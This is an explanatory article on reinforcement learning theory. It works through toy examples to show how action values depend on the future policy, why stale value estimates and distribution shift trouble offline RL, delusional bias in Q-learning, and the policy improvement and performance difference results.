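# Why the value of an action depends on the future policy, and how this causes distribution shift in reinforcement learning

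## Values, policies and learning from recorded data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from numerical rewards how to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many methods rely on estimating how much reward the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now. That amount depends on what the agent does afterwards, which changes as it learns. This dependence causes the most trouble when the agent must learn from a fixed record of decisions that another policy made.

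### Returns and values

Suppose a commuter is on her way to work. At each moment she is in some state, such as being at home or at the station, and in each state she can choose between actions. From home she can drive to the office, which takes 50 minutes, or walk to the station, which takes 10. At the station she can board a fast train (20 minutes) or a slow one (50 minutes). Each action brings a reward, a number that measures its immediate result. She wants to spend as little time as possible travelling, so the reward is minus the number of minutes the action takes. Her policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At home she drives on four days out of five and walks on the other, and at the station she always boards the slow train out of habit.

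The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For a short journey that is sure to end, γ can be 1, and the commuter's return is minus her total travel time. A smaller γ makes distant rewards count for less. Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), illustrates this with a corridor of three squares, where stepping out at the bottom end earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns nothing. With γ = 0, only the last step out has any value. With γ = 1, going up from the middle square is worth as much as going down, because the agent can turn round and still collect the full reward. With γ = 0.9, going down from the middle is worth 0.9 and going up about 0.73, so the shorter path has the higher value.

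The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when π chooses every action, including the first. The action value, or Q-value, Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. For the commuter, driving has a value of −50. Walking has a value of −60, because she spends ten minutes on foot and then 50 on the slow train, which she always boards. She drives 80% of the time and walks 20% of the time, so her state value at home is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−60) = −52.

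The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is how much better an action is than what π does on average in that state. Driving has an advantage of +2, and walking has an advantage of −8. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the action value when every later choice is optimal. For the walk to the station it is −30, since an optimal traveller boards the fast train. Both −60 and −30 are correct values for the same ten-minute walk, and they differ only because the traveller follows a different policy on the platform in each case.

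### The Bellman equation

The value of an action and the values of the actions that may follow it are tied together by a relation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a given policy it reads

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q^π(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from π.

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action π picks in s′. The next state may depend on chance. For example, on some mornings the walk might end at a station with no trains running. E is the average over s′ and a′. Q^π(s′,a′) is the expected return from that point on, and γ discounts it by one step.

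In the commuter's case the equation gives −10 + 1 × (−50) = −60 for walking. On a longer journey Q^π(s′,a′) would itself contain the choice after that, and so on to the end. The equation for Q* has the same shape, except that the highest value available in s′ replaces the average over a′:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′)].

### Evaluating and improving a policy

Policy evaluation means estimating the action values Q^π of a given policy π. If there are few states, and the rewards and the probabilities of each next state are known, the Bellman equation gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, and a computer can solve these equations together. It can also start from any guess at the values and repeatedly update them using the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that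 this process converges to Q^π. If the discount factor γ is below 1, each update of all the values multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Policy improvement means changing the policy so that it favours actions with higher estimated values. In the simplest version, the new policy is greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state. Policy iteration alternates between policy evaluation and policy improvement until the policy stops changing.

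| Policy under evaluation | Drive | Walk to station | Fast train | Slow train | State value at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually drives; takes the slow train | −50 | −60 | −20 | −50 | −52 |
| Always drives; would take the fast train | −50 | −30 | −20 | −50 | −50 |
| Walks; takes the fast train | −50 | −30 | −20 | −50 | −30 |

The original values favour the fast train at the station and the car at home, so the improved policy always drives. The value of walking rises to −30 only when she evaluates that policy, and after the next improvement she goes to the station. The policy then takes the highest-valued action in every state, so the procedure stops. Murphy explains that it always stops in a finite problem, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies and every round before the last produces a strictly better one.

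In the first improvement, she rejected the walk because its value was −60 under her old policy. In the same step, she gave up the habit that made that value correct, so it no longer applied. Here the mistake added only one round, because she could re-evaluate the new policy exactly.

### Learning values from experience

The commuter could fill in that table because she knew all the timings. An agent usually lacks this knowledge and has to estimate values from transitions, which are records of the form (s, a, r, s′) that give the state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. In Monte Carlo estimation, the most direct method, the agent follows the policy to the end of an episode and adds up the rewards. This requires no assumptions about later values, but the agent has to wait until the episode ends, and the totals vary a lot between episodes when they include many random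 rewards.

The usual alternative is bootstrapping, which uses the current value estimate at the next state as part of the training target for this state. After each transition, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s,a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′,a′). Murphy gives an example in the three-square corridor, with γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at zero. In the first episode, only the estimate for the last step out changes, to 1. In the second, the estimate for the step before it becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third, the estimate for the step before that becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward in this way, and so do errors, because each estimate takes in any error in the one after it.

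The choice of a′ determines which values the agent learns. SARSA, named after the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′, uses the action that the agent's policy takes next, so it estimates Q^π. Q-learning uses the action with the highest current estimate, whatever the agent does next, so it estimates Q*. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, Q-learning converges to Q* provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. The need to keep trying every action is one reason agents explore, for instance by taking a random action a small fraction of the time.

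Most problems of interest have far too many states for a table of values, so a neural network estimates the values. Actor-critic methods learn two components: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates action values or state values for that policy. Training the critic is policy evaluation and training the actor is policy improvement, but in practice neither runs to completion before the other resumes. Levine and colleagues treat policy iteration as the limiting case in which both run to completion, with data that contains every possible transition. Short of that limit, the policy keeps changing while the critic estimates its values. Murphy therefore recommends a faster learning rate, or more updates, for the critic than for the actor, so that the critic's estimates stay close to the values of the current policy.

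Another difficulty of bootstrapping with a network is that the same weights produce both the estimate and the target, so updating the estimate also moves the target. A common remedy is a target network, a copy of the value network that supplies the targets. The learner either refreshes the copy at intervals, perhaps every thousand steps, or updates it as a slow moving average of the main network. This steadies training but doesn't guarantee that it converges. A well-known example, which Murphy reproduces, has seven states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. Ordinary bootstrapped updates still push the weights towards infinity when the data comes from a different policy than the one being evaluated. The value estimates in this example are linear in their weights, and for such estimates, using data from the evaluated policy prevents this divergence.

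The other standard component is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the learner draws random samples for training. Long-Ji Lin introduced the idea in 1992, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used it to train a network to play video games from screen images. As *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) explains, mixing older and newer experience breaks up the correlation between successive samples and lets the learner use a rare event more than once.

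Transitions from an abandoned policy are still useful because the reward and the next state depend only on s and a, not on the rule that selected a. The commuter's record of a ten-minute walk remains accurate however she travels from the station. The next action, a′, does depend on the policy, so the general actor-critic algorithm that Levine and colleagues describe takes s, a, r and s′ from the buffer but samples a′ from the current policy. The critic then has to estimate a value for a′, even if the buffer contains no example of that action.

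### Where the data comes from

In on-policy learning, the agent updates its policy only with data it has collected using that same policy. This keeps the data matched to the policy, but the agent must gather a new set of experiences after every update, as Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) observe in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

Off-policy learning can also use data from other policies. Typically the agent runs its latest policy, adds the results to a replay buffer, and trains on a mixture of data from that policy and many earlier versions. Because the agent keeps collecting new data, it can correct the critic's errors. If the critic overrates an action, the updated policy will tend to take it, and training on the worse-than-predicted results lowers the estimate.

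Offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, means learning a policy from a fixed dataset with no new interaction. The policy that produced the data is the behaviour policy, β. It is often unknown, and it may be a mixture of many people's habits. Medicine is the standard example. Nobody would try out a half-trained policy on patients, but hospitals hold long records of what physicians did and how the patients fared. Robotics and driving are similar, because trial and error there is slow, expensive or dangerous.

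An off-policy method such as Q-learning can be made offline with a small code change, by filling the buffer with the dataset and setting the number of new steps to zero. But Prudencio and colleagues report that off-policy methods often fail when they have only recorded data, because they are designed to correct mistakes through further interaction. Without that interaction, an overrated action stays overrated. If the commuter's records come entirely from days on the slow train, they contain no information about how long the fast one takes, and more computation cannot supply it.

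A learner could avoid the difficulty by copying the recorded decisions, a method called behaviour cloning. This works well when the data comes from an expert. But offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than β, and a policy can only do better by acting differently in some states. The resulting difference between the states and actions in the data and those the new policy produces is called distribution shift.

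Many of the experiments on offline learning use a common benchmark, which Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, introduced. Its best-known tasks ask simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) to run, and the datasets for each robot differ in the policy behind them:

- Random data comes from an untrained policy.
- Medium data comes from a policy whose training stopped early, at *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it, about a third of expert performance.
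- Medium-replay data is everything in the replay buffer up to the point where training reached the medium level.
- Expert data comes from a fully trained policy, and medium-expert data mixes medium and expert in equal parts.

The benchmark reports a normalised score, 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score), so that 0 matches an agent that acts at random and 100 matches an expert. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the reference scores for a given robot are the same for every dataset, which makes results from poor and good data directly comparable. Researchers obtain the score by running the finished policy in the simulator. Fu and colleagues chose simulators because a new policy may take actions that the dataset lacks, and methods for judging it from the records alone were not yet reliable enough.

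A learner that has only recorded data must still choose which actions to favour, and it does so using values it estimated for a particular policy. Are those estimates still accurate after the policy changes?

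## How an action's value depends on every later choice

An action's value is the average return over everything that may follow the action, and much of what follows depends on the policy. This dependence is easy to overlook in the Bellman equation because a single term, Q^π(s′,a′), stands for everything after the first step.

### Unrolling the Bellman equation

To see the rest, replace Q^π(s′,a′) by its own Bellman equation, do the same for the value that then appears one step later, and keep going. Writing s₁, s₂, … for the later states and a₁, a₂, … for the later actions gives

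Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s₁|s,a) π(a₁|s₁) [ r(s₁,a₁) + γ Σ P(s₂|s₁,a₁) π(a₂|s₂) [ r(s₂,a₂) + … ] ]

The first sum runs over every possible s₁ and a₁, and the second over every possible s₂ and a₂. P(s₁|s,a) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s₁. The environment determines the rewards and these transition probabilities. The policy contributes a factor π at every step after the first, so the weight on a reward ten steps away includes ten action probabilities as factors. Changing any one of them changes the weight.

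Q^π(s,a) depends on the policy only in states the agent can reach after taking a in s. The first action is given, so the probability π(a|s) doesn't affect the value unless the agent can return to s later. Even an action that π never takes has a value.

If γ = 0, every term after r(s,a) is zero, so an action's value is its expected immediate reward, whatever the policy. The same is true if the episode ends after one decision, for example when a website shows each visitor a single advert. In both cases, an estimate from old data stays correct however much the policy changes.

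Later choices can change an action's value even if no action has a lasting effect. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) describes an endless corridor in which the agent moves forward one state at every step, whichever action it takes. Going up gives a reward of 1 and going down gives 0. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the policy chooses by tossing a coin. The later rewards are then worth 4.5 in total, so going up now has a value of 5.5 and going down has a value of 4.5. If the policy changes to always going up, the later rewards are worth 9, and the two values become 10 and 9. Both values roughly double, although each action's immediate result is unchanged and neither action affects anything later.

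Pan and colleagues regard this as distribution shift, because the old policy generated the data but the predictions are about returns under the new one. In the corridor, the agent passes through the same states under both policies, and only the actions it takes there differ.

### A choice behind a door

In the corridor, both values rise together, so the better action stays better, but in other problems the ranking can change. For example, suppose an agent at state S has two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. "Door" gives no reward and leads to a second state, D, where action x gives a reward of 0 and action y gives a reward of 10, and either one ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

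The behaviour policy β picks y only 20% of the time, so the state value of D is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the value of the door is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Once the policy always picks y, the value of the door is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| Probability of y at D | State value of D | Value of "door" | Value of "safe" | Better action at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 5 | safe |
| 20% (β) | 2 | 1.8 | 5 | safe |
| 5/9, about 56% | 5.6 | 5 | 5 | tie |
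| 100% | 10 | 9 | 5 | door |

The value of "safe" is 5 in every row because the agent makes no further choices after it. The value of "door" depends only on the policy at D, so it is 9 even under a policy that never opens the door, provided that the policy would pick y on the other side.

If an agent learned the value 1.8 from β's data and then switched to y at D, 1.8 would become a stale value, meaning an estimate still in use after the policy it was made for has changed. The estimate accurately measured what happened when β went through the door, but it would lead the agent to keep choosing "safe" and collecting 5 when 9 was available.

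### The effect of a small change

How far does an earlier value move when the policy changes slightly at one later state? Raise π(a′|s′) by a small amount and leave the other probabilities alone for the moment. On each arrival at s′, the agent now takes a′ slightly more often, and each extra a′ brings an expected return of Q^π(s′,a′) from then on. The agent arrives at step t with probability Pr(s_t = s′), and discounting multiplies what follows by γ^t. Adding up over all later steps gives the rate of change:

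∂Q^π(s,a) / ∂π(a′|s′) = [ Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s′), over t = 1, 2, … ] × Q^π(s′,a′)

Differentiating the Bellman equation gives the same result. The derivative of γE[V^π(s₁)] has two parts. The first, γ Pr(s₁ = s′) Q^π(s′,a′), is the direct effect if s₁ = s′. The second is γ times the average derivative of the next action value, and expanding that derivative the same way gives the term for t = 2, and so on. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the corresponding formula for state values, where the sum starts at t = 0 because the policy also chooses the first action.

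The sum in brackets is the discounted number of visits to s′. These numbers for all states form the policy's visitation distribution. Many papers multiply them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1.

The probabilities at s′ must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. If the extra probability for a′ comes from another action b, the net rate is the discounted number of visits times Q^π(s′,a′) − Q^π(s′,b). In the door example, the agent always reaches D at the first step, so the discounted number of visits is 0.9. Since y is worth 10 more than x, each percentage point of probability that moves from x to y adds 0.09 to the value of the door. A later choice has a large effect on an earlier value if the agent is likely to face that choice soon and the actions available there differ a lot in value.

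This rate applies to small changes, and it can badly underestimate the effect of changing the policy at many states together. Suppose an agent must choose correctly at ten states in a row to earn a reward of 1, and any mistake ends the episode. If the policy chooses correctly a quarter of the time at each state, its chance of success is about one in a million. Perfecting the choice at one state raises this to only about four in a million, but perfecting it at all ten raises it to 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a similar result for a long chain of states in which the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time. The derivatives are exponentially small in the length of the chain, even though the policy is far from optimal.

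### The exact effect of any change

There is also an exact formula for a change of any size, from a policy π to a new policy π′. Both policies receive the same expected reward for taking a in s, so any difference between the two action values comes from the next state onwards:

Q^π′(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = γ E[V^π′(s₁) − V^π(s₁)]

At s₁ the new policy draws an action a₁. Adding and subtracting Q^π(s₁,a₁) splits the difference in state values into two parts:

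V^π′(s₁) − V^π(s₁) = E[Q^π(s₁,a₁) − V^π(s₁)] + E[Q^π′(s₁,a₁) − Q^π(s₁,a₁)]

The first part is the average of A^π(s₁,a₁), the old policy's advantage for the action the new policy takes. The second part is the original difference again, one step later, so the same split applies to it. Each repetition multiplies the remainder by another factor γ. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the remainder shrinks to nothing and leaves

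Q^π′(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) = Σ γ^t E[A^π(s_t,a_t)], over t = 1, 2, …, with the later states and actions drawn from π′.

The door example has only one later choice. Under β, the state value of D is 2, so y has an advantage of 10 − 2 = 8. Discounting this by one step gives 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which equals the rise from 1.8 to 9.

The version of this identity for state values is called the performance difference lemma. Most papers cite Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) for it. That paper multiplies all values by 1 − γ, so its formula looks slightly different. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Ronald Howard's 1960 work. The lemma implies the policy improvement theorem, because if the new policy's actions have a non-negative average advantage in every state, no term in the sum is negative, and the new policy is at least as good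 as the old one.

In an environment without randomness, the identity holds for each sequence of actions as well as on average. If the agent opens the door and picks y, its return is 1.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 9. If it picks x, which has an advantage of −2 under β, its return is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. For random environments, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) add a luck term at each step in *Skill or Luck?*. This term measures how much better the next state turned out than the average next state for that action. For example, a lottery ticket has the same expected reward whichever numbers the buyer picks, so a win is entirely luck. The luck terms average to zero under any policy, so they do not appear in the identity.

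The identity combines the old policy's advantages with the new policy's state visits. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* states it the other way round, with the old policy's visits and the new policy's action values. Both versions are exact, but each includes a quantity that depends on the new policy. A learner with data from the old policy alone can estimate the old visits and the old values, but combining them gives only an approximation.

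The approximation may be poor if the new policy visits different states. Kakade and Langford point out that an optimal policy may visit states that the current policy rarely reaches. The available advantages may be small on average over the states the current policy visits, but large over the states an optimal policy visits. A policy that is far from optimal can therefore seem to have little room for improvement.

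### How small changes add up

A policy change that looks negligible at each step can have a large effect over a long episode. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each safe action, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. At each step it could instead take a fatal action, which gives no reward and ends the episode. If the policy never takes the fatal action, a safe action has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

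If the policy instead takes the fatal action 1% of the time, a safe action still gives a reward of 1 and leads to the next step. But to collect the reward t steps later, the agent has to avoid the fatal action t times, which it does with probability 0.99^t. Discounting multiplies that reward by another 0.99^t. The value of a safe action is therefore 1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + …, or about 50.3, which is about half its value when the policy never takes the fatal action.

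The identity gives the same answer. Under the old policy, the fatal action has an advantage of 0 − 100 = −100. At step t, the agent has survived with probability 0.99^(t−1) and takes the fatal action with probability 0.01. Multiplying the advantage by these two probabilities and the discount, then summing over all steps, gives a loss of about 49.7.

A learner might use only the old policy's visits and values to make its prediction. The old policy always survives, so the discounted number of later visits is 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99. A 1% chance of losing 100 at each visit gives a predicted loss of 99, leaving a value of 1. This prediction is far too low because it counts fatal actions at steps that the agent does not live to reach.

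| Chance of the fatal action per step | Value of a safe action | Prediction from old visits and old values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 1 |
| 10% | 9.2 | −890 |

The prediction is accurate when the chance per step is much smaller than 1 − γ, which is 1% here. In the last row the predicted value is negative, which is impossible because no reward in this problem is negative. With γ = 0.9, a 1% chance per step would lower the value of a safe action only from 10 to about 9.2. So whether a change in policy counts as small depends on γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

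### Why advantages sometimes change less

In Pan and colleagues' corridor, going up is always worth exactly 1 more than going down, even when both values double. The later rewards are the same after either action, so they cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. The advantage of going up is 1 − π(up|s), which depends only on the policy at the current state.

Pan and colleagues prove more generally that if the expected state value at some later time is the same whichever action the agent takes now, the current advantages depend only on rewards before that time. They expect this condition to hold approximately in many problems. For example, if nearly every route through a building passes through the same doorway, the choices before the doorway have little effect on where the agent goes after it.

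They tested the idea on a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used on-policy method, and used simulations to estimate how much the action values and advantages of 3,072 state-action pairs changed between updates. The advantages were more stable than the action values throughout training. This is a direct measurement, but from only one small game.

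Advantages are less stable when actions lead to separate branches, as they do at S. If the agent chooses between "safe" and "door" with equal probability and follows β at D, the door's advantage is 1.8 − 3.4 = −1.6. If the agent keeps the same probabilities at S but always picks y at D, the advantage changes sign to 9 − 7 = +2.

Advantages also cannot simply replace values in bootstrapping. Pan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent chooses between two actions with no immediate reward. Each leads to a state with only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Because an action with no alternatives has an advantage of zero, the immediate reward and the next advantage are both zero whichever action the agent chooses first. A learner that bootstrapped from them would never learn that its first choice affects later reward.

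They solve this by training a network to divide up whole returns, or returns over many steps, among the advantages of the actions taken. Their method outscored a standard way of estimating advantages on all five small games they tried and on 32 of 49 Atari games, and did worse on 10 of the Atari games. *Skill or Luck?*, by Pan and Schölkopf, extended the method to data from other policies. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) then reduced the computation it needs and adapted it to games where the agent cannot observe the full state. On 47 Atari games, the resulting agent performed about as well as Rainbow, a well-known descendant of deep Q-learning, with a tenth of the data. It also had a memory and a much deeper network, so this comparison alone does not show how much the more stable target contributed.

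### Does Q-learning avoid the problem?

Q-learning estimates Q*, which does not depend on the agent's current policy. It can therefore learn from data collected by other policies, but not every dataset is sufficient, and its value estimates can still become stale.

Q* is a fixed target, so Q*(S, door) is 9 whether β picks y often or never. But 9 is the return for an agent that will pick y. An agent that goes through the door and then follows β gets 1.8 on average, and it would have done better to take the 5.

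The same gap appears when an agent keeps exploring. Suppose the agent with the fatal action occasionally tries actions at random, and so makes a fatal mistake 1% of the time. It receives a single offer of 60 to stop. Q* gives continuing a value of 100, which is correct only if the agent stops exploring. An agent that follows Q* therefore declines, even though its actual expected return from continuing is about 50 if its next action is safe. SARSA estimates Q^π, so it would learn the lower value and the agent would accept.

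Learning adds a further difficulty because the agent does not yet have Q*. Its training target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where Q is the current estimate. Taking the maximum amounts to following the policy that is greedy with respect to that estimate, and this policy changes whenever the estimates change order. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. After one experience of y, its estimate is 5, so the target for the door is 4.5 and "safe" still looks better. After a second experience, the estimate is 7.5 and the target is 6.75. The door's own estimate reflects an earlier greedy policy until the agent opens the door again or replays a record of doing so. The maximum may also select an action whose estimate is too high because that action rarely appears in the data.

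These intermediate errors fade as the estimates converge when the values are stored in a table and there is plenty of data, but they may persist when the values come from a function that shares its weights among many states.

### Delusional bias

The Q-learning target takes the maximum separately at each next state, as if the agent could take the best action in all of them. This is always possible when a table stores a separate value for each state and action. But if the same weights produce all the estimates, raising an action's value in one state may lower its value in another, and some combinations of greedy choices may be impossible for any setting of the weights. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) call the error delusional bias when an estimated value relies on a combination of later choices that no representable policy can make.

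Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action a₂ moves the agent one state along, and taking it in the last state pays 2 and ends the episode. Action a₁ normally ends the episode with no reward. In the first state, however, a₁ pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of sending the agent directly to the last state. The learner has only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, with which to estimate all eight values:

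| State | Estimate for a₁ | Estimate for a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| Second | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| Third | 0 | −θ₁ |
| Fourth | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

The ideal policy takes a₂ everywhere and earns 2. A greedy policy takes a₂ in the second state only if θ₁ is positive, and in the third only if θ₁ is negative, so no greedy policy can earn 2. The best policy available takes a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the last, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = 0.5 produce it.

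Q-learning does not find these weights. When θ₁ is negative, a₂ has a high estimate in the third state, and this becomes the target for a₂ in the second. But raising the estimate in the second state requires raising θ₁, which lowers the estimate in the third, so the two updates conflict. In the case that Lu and colleagues work out, where the agent acts at random half the time, θ₁ settles at about −0.235 and θ₂ at about 0.279. The estimate for a₂ in the last state has fallen to 0.235, below the 0.279 for a₁, so the resulting policy takes a₁ there and earns only 0.3.

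The two weights can represent the better policy. Lu and colleagues show that the learner reaches 0.5 if it leaves out the updates that depend on incompatible choices. In other examples, the same conflict causes the weights to diverge or the policy to cycle. A larger network can represent more combinations of choices, but no network of fixed size can represent every combination.

Their remedy is to record which later choices each value depends on. For every state and action, the learner keeps several candidate values, each with an information set, which is the set of weights whose greedy policy makes those later choices. An update may combine two values only if their information sets overlap. If no weights satisfy all the conditions, the learner discards the candidate. At the end, it picks the candidate with the highest value at the starting state and uses weights from that candidate's information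 set.

Lu and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy the approximator can represent, given a way to check whether a set of choices is compatible. In tests on two small grid worlds with randomly chosen features, standard methods ended with a policy with a value of zero in 9 of 10 trials on one grid and in all 10 on the other, while the new method came close to the best possible return. The proofs cover values stored in a table and use the approximator only to restrict which policies are possible. Computation is the main obstacle, because checking compatibility is easy for linear estimates but intractable in general for neural networks.

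A version that takes less computation only discourages incompatible choices. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) penalizes the network whenever it values an action above the one an earlier target assumed the agent would take. The penalty alone, added to deep Q-learning at a single fixed strength, improved the scores on 11 of 19 Atari games.

They then combined the penalty with a search that keeps up to 16 candidate value functions, and retrained only the last layer of existing networks for 59 games. Scores rose by an average of 189% over the original networks, though a few games with enormous gains account for much of the average. A fairer comparison is with 16 networks that had the same extra training but no penalty. The full method was at least 10% better than these in 16 games, 1 to 10% better in 19, about the same in 16, and more than 1% worse in 8.

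Su and colleagues take the improvement as strong evidence that delusional bias occurs in practice. The evidence is indirect, since they infer the bias from higher scores, and both the penalty and the search through alternative choices could raise scores for other reasons. They also note that the bias may not arise in policy iteration or in methods that adjust the policy directly. When a critic evaluates one explicit policy, all the later choices in its targets come from that policy, so they are compatible. Its estimates are values of that policy, so they can become inaccurate as soon as the policy changes.

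## When old values still lead to a better policy

Each policy improvement makes the values it relied on out of date, because they were computed for the old policy. But in a finite problem with exact values, policy iteration never makes the policy worse and always reaches an optimal one.

### The policy improvement theorem

Suppose a learner knows the exact values of its policy π and uses them to choose a new policy π′. The policy improvement theorem, which follows from the performance difference lemma, states that if

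E[Q^π(s,a)] ≥ V^π(s) in every state s, with a drawn from π′,

then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s. A greedy policy always meets the condition, because the highest action value in a state is at least as high as the average.

The condition concerns an agent that takes one action from π′ and then goes back to π. An agent that has adopted π′ never goes back, so it is not obvious why the old values should be relevant to it. A direct proof postpones the return to π one step at a time:

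1. By assumption, following π′ for one step and then π is at least as good as following π throughout, whatever the starting state.
2. Suppose the agent instead follows π′ for two steps and then π. After its first action it is in some state s₁, where one more step of π′ is at least as good as going back to π immediately. Two steps of π′ are therefore at least as good as one.
3. In the same way, three steps are at least as good as two, and so on. The part of the return that still depends on π shrinks by a factor γ each time, so in the limit only V^π′ remains.

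In symbols, with π′ choosing the actions,

V^π(s) ≤ E[r₀ + γV^π(s₁)] ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V^π(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ V^π′(s).

An exact improvement lowers no state value, so it lowers no action value either. Stale values may therefore be too low, but never too high. An agent that relies on them may overlook a good action, but on average it will earn at least as much as they predict.

The door example shows both effects. Suppose β chooses "safe" and "door" equally often at S and chooses y 20% of the time at D.

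| Policy | Value of "safe" | Value of "door" | Return from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| After round 1: "safe" at S, y at D | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| After round 2: "door" at S, y at D | 5 | 9 | 9 |

In the first round, the learner compares 1.8 with 5 and chooses "safe". It also switches to y at D, which makes the 1.8 out of date. The return still rises from 3.4 to 5. When the learner evaluates the new policy, it finds that the door is now worth 9, so it opens the door in the second round and changes nothing in the third.

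The stale value delayed the best policy by one round but never lowered the return. Longer chains of decisions cause longer delays. Suppose the agent first reaches another state, where it chooses between a reward of 5 and a door that leads to S. That door is worth 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.06 under β, 4.5 after the first round and 8.1 after the second, so the agent opens it only in the third round.

### When the values are approximate

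The theorem requires the new policy to choose well in every state. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that a learner using estimated values will usually choose actions with a negative advantage in some states.

Suppose the estimated state values of π are wrong by at most ε. The learner picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. The error can make one action look better by γε and another look worse by γε, so the chosen action may be up to 2γε worse than the best one. If the agent makes a mistake of this size at every step, the discounted losses add up to

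2γε/(1−γ).

Kakade and Langford cite a standard guarantee that a greedy update lowers the policy's value in any state by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the value estimates. This multiple is 18 when γ = 0.9 and 198 when γ = 0.99.

Losses close to this limit are possible even in a tiny problem. Suppose an agent in a room can stay, for a reward of −1.7 per step, or leave and receive no further reward. The old policy leaves at once, so the room and outside both have a true value of 0 under that policy. The learner overestimates the room's value by 1 and underestimates the value of being outside by 1. With γ = 0.9, staying appears to be worth −1.7 + 0.9 = −0.8, and leaving appears to be worth −0.9. The greedy policy therefore stays forever and has a return of −17. If both estimates had been 1 too high, the errors would have cancelled and the agent would have left.

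### Mixing the new policy with the old

Kakade and Langford looked for an update that improves the policy even if the proposed policy π′ chooses badly in some states. The performance difference lemma depends on how often the new policy visits each state, which the learner does not yet know. Kakade and Langford instead average the old advantages of π′'s actions, weighting each state by the old policy's discounted visits, scaled to add up to 1. They call this average the policy advantage, A.

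To see how this can go wrong, suppose the old policy at S chooses "safe" 99% of the time and otherwise opens the door and picks y. Its return is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 9 = 5.04. The learner has seen little of D and misjudges the actions there, so it proposes a policy that always opens the door and then picks x. Under the old policy, opening the door has an advantage of 9 − 5.04 = 3.96, and picking x has an advantage of −10. The prediction weights the advantage at D by the old policy's discounted visits to D, which are 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the predicted gain is 3.96 − 0.009 × 10 = 3.87. But the proposed policy reaches D every time, so its actual return is 0.

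Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way to the proposed policy:

π_new(a|s) = (1−α)π(a|s) + απ′(a|s).

At each step, the agent follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise. In the example this gives:

| α | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| 10% | 5.43 | 5.34 |
| 20% | 5.81 | 5.46 |
| 50% | 6.98 | 4.75 |
| 100% | 8.91 | 0 |

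The agent loses reward only if it both opens the door and picks x. For small α it seldom does both, because the chance that both choices come from π′ is α². The predicted gain is proportional to α, so a small enough step improves the policy despite the bad choice at D.

Kakade and Langford prove that the gain in return is at least

α/(1−γ) × [A − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α))].

Here ε measures how good or bad the proposed choices can be in a single state, not the approximation error from the previous subsection. Each state has an average old advantage over the actions π′ would choose there, and ε is the largest absolute value of these averages. In the example it is 10, because of the choice of x at D.

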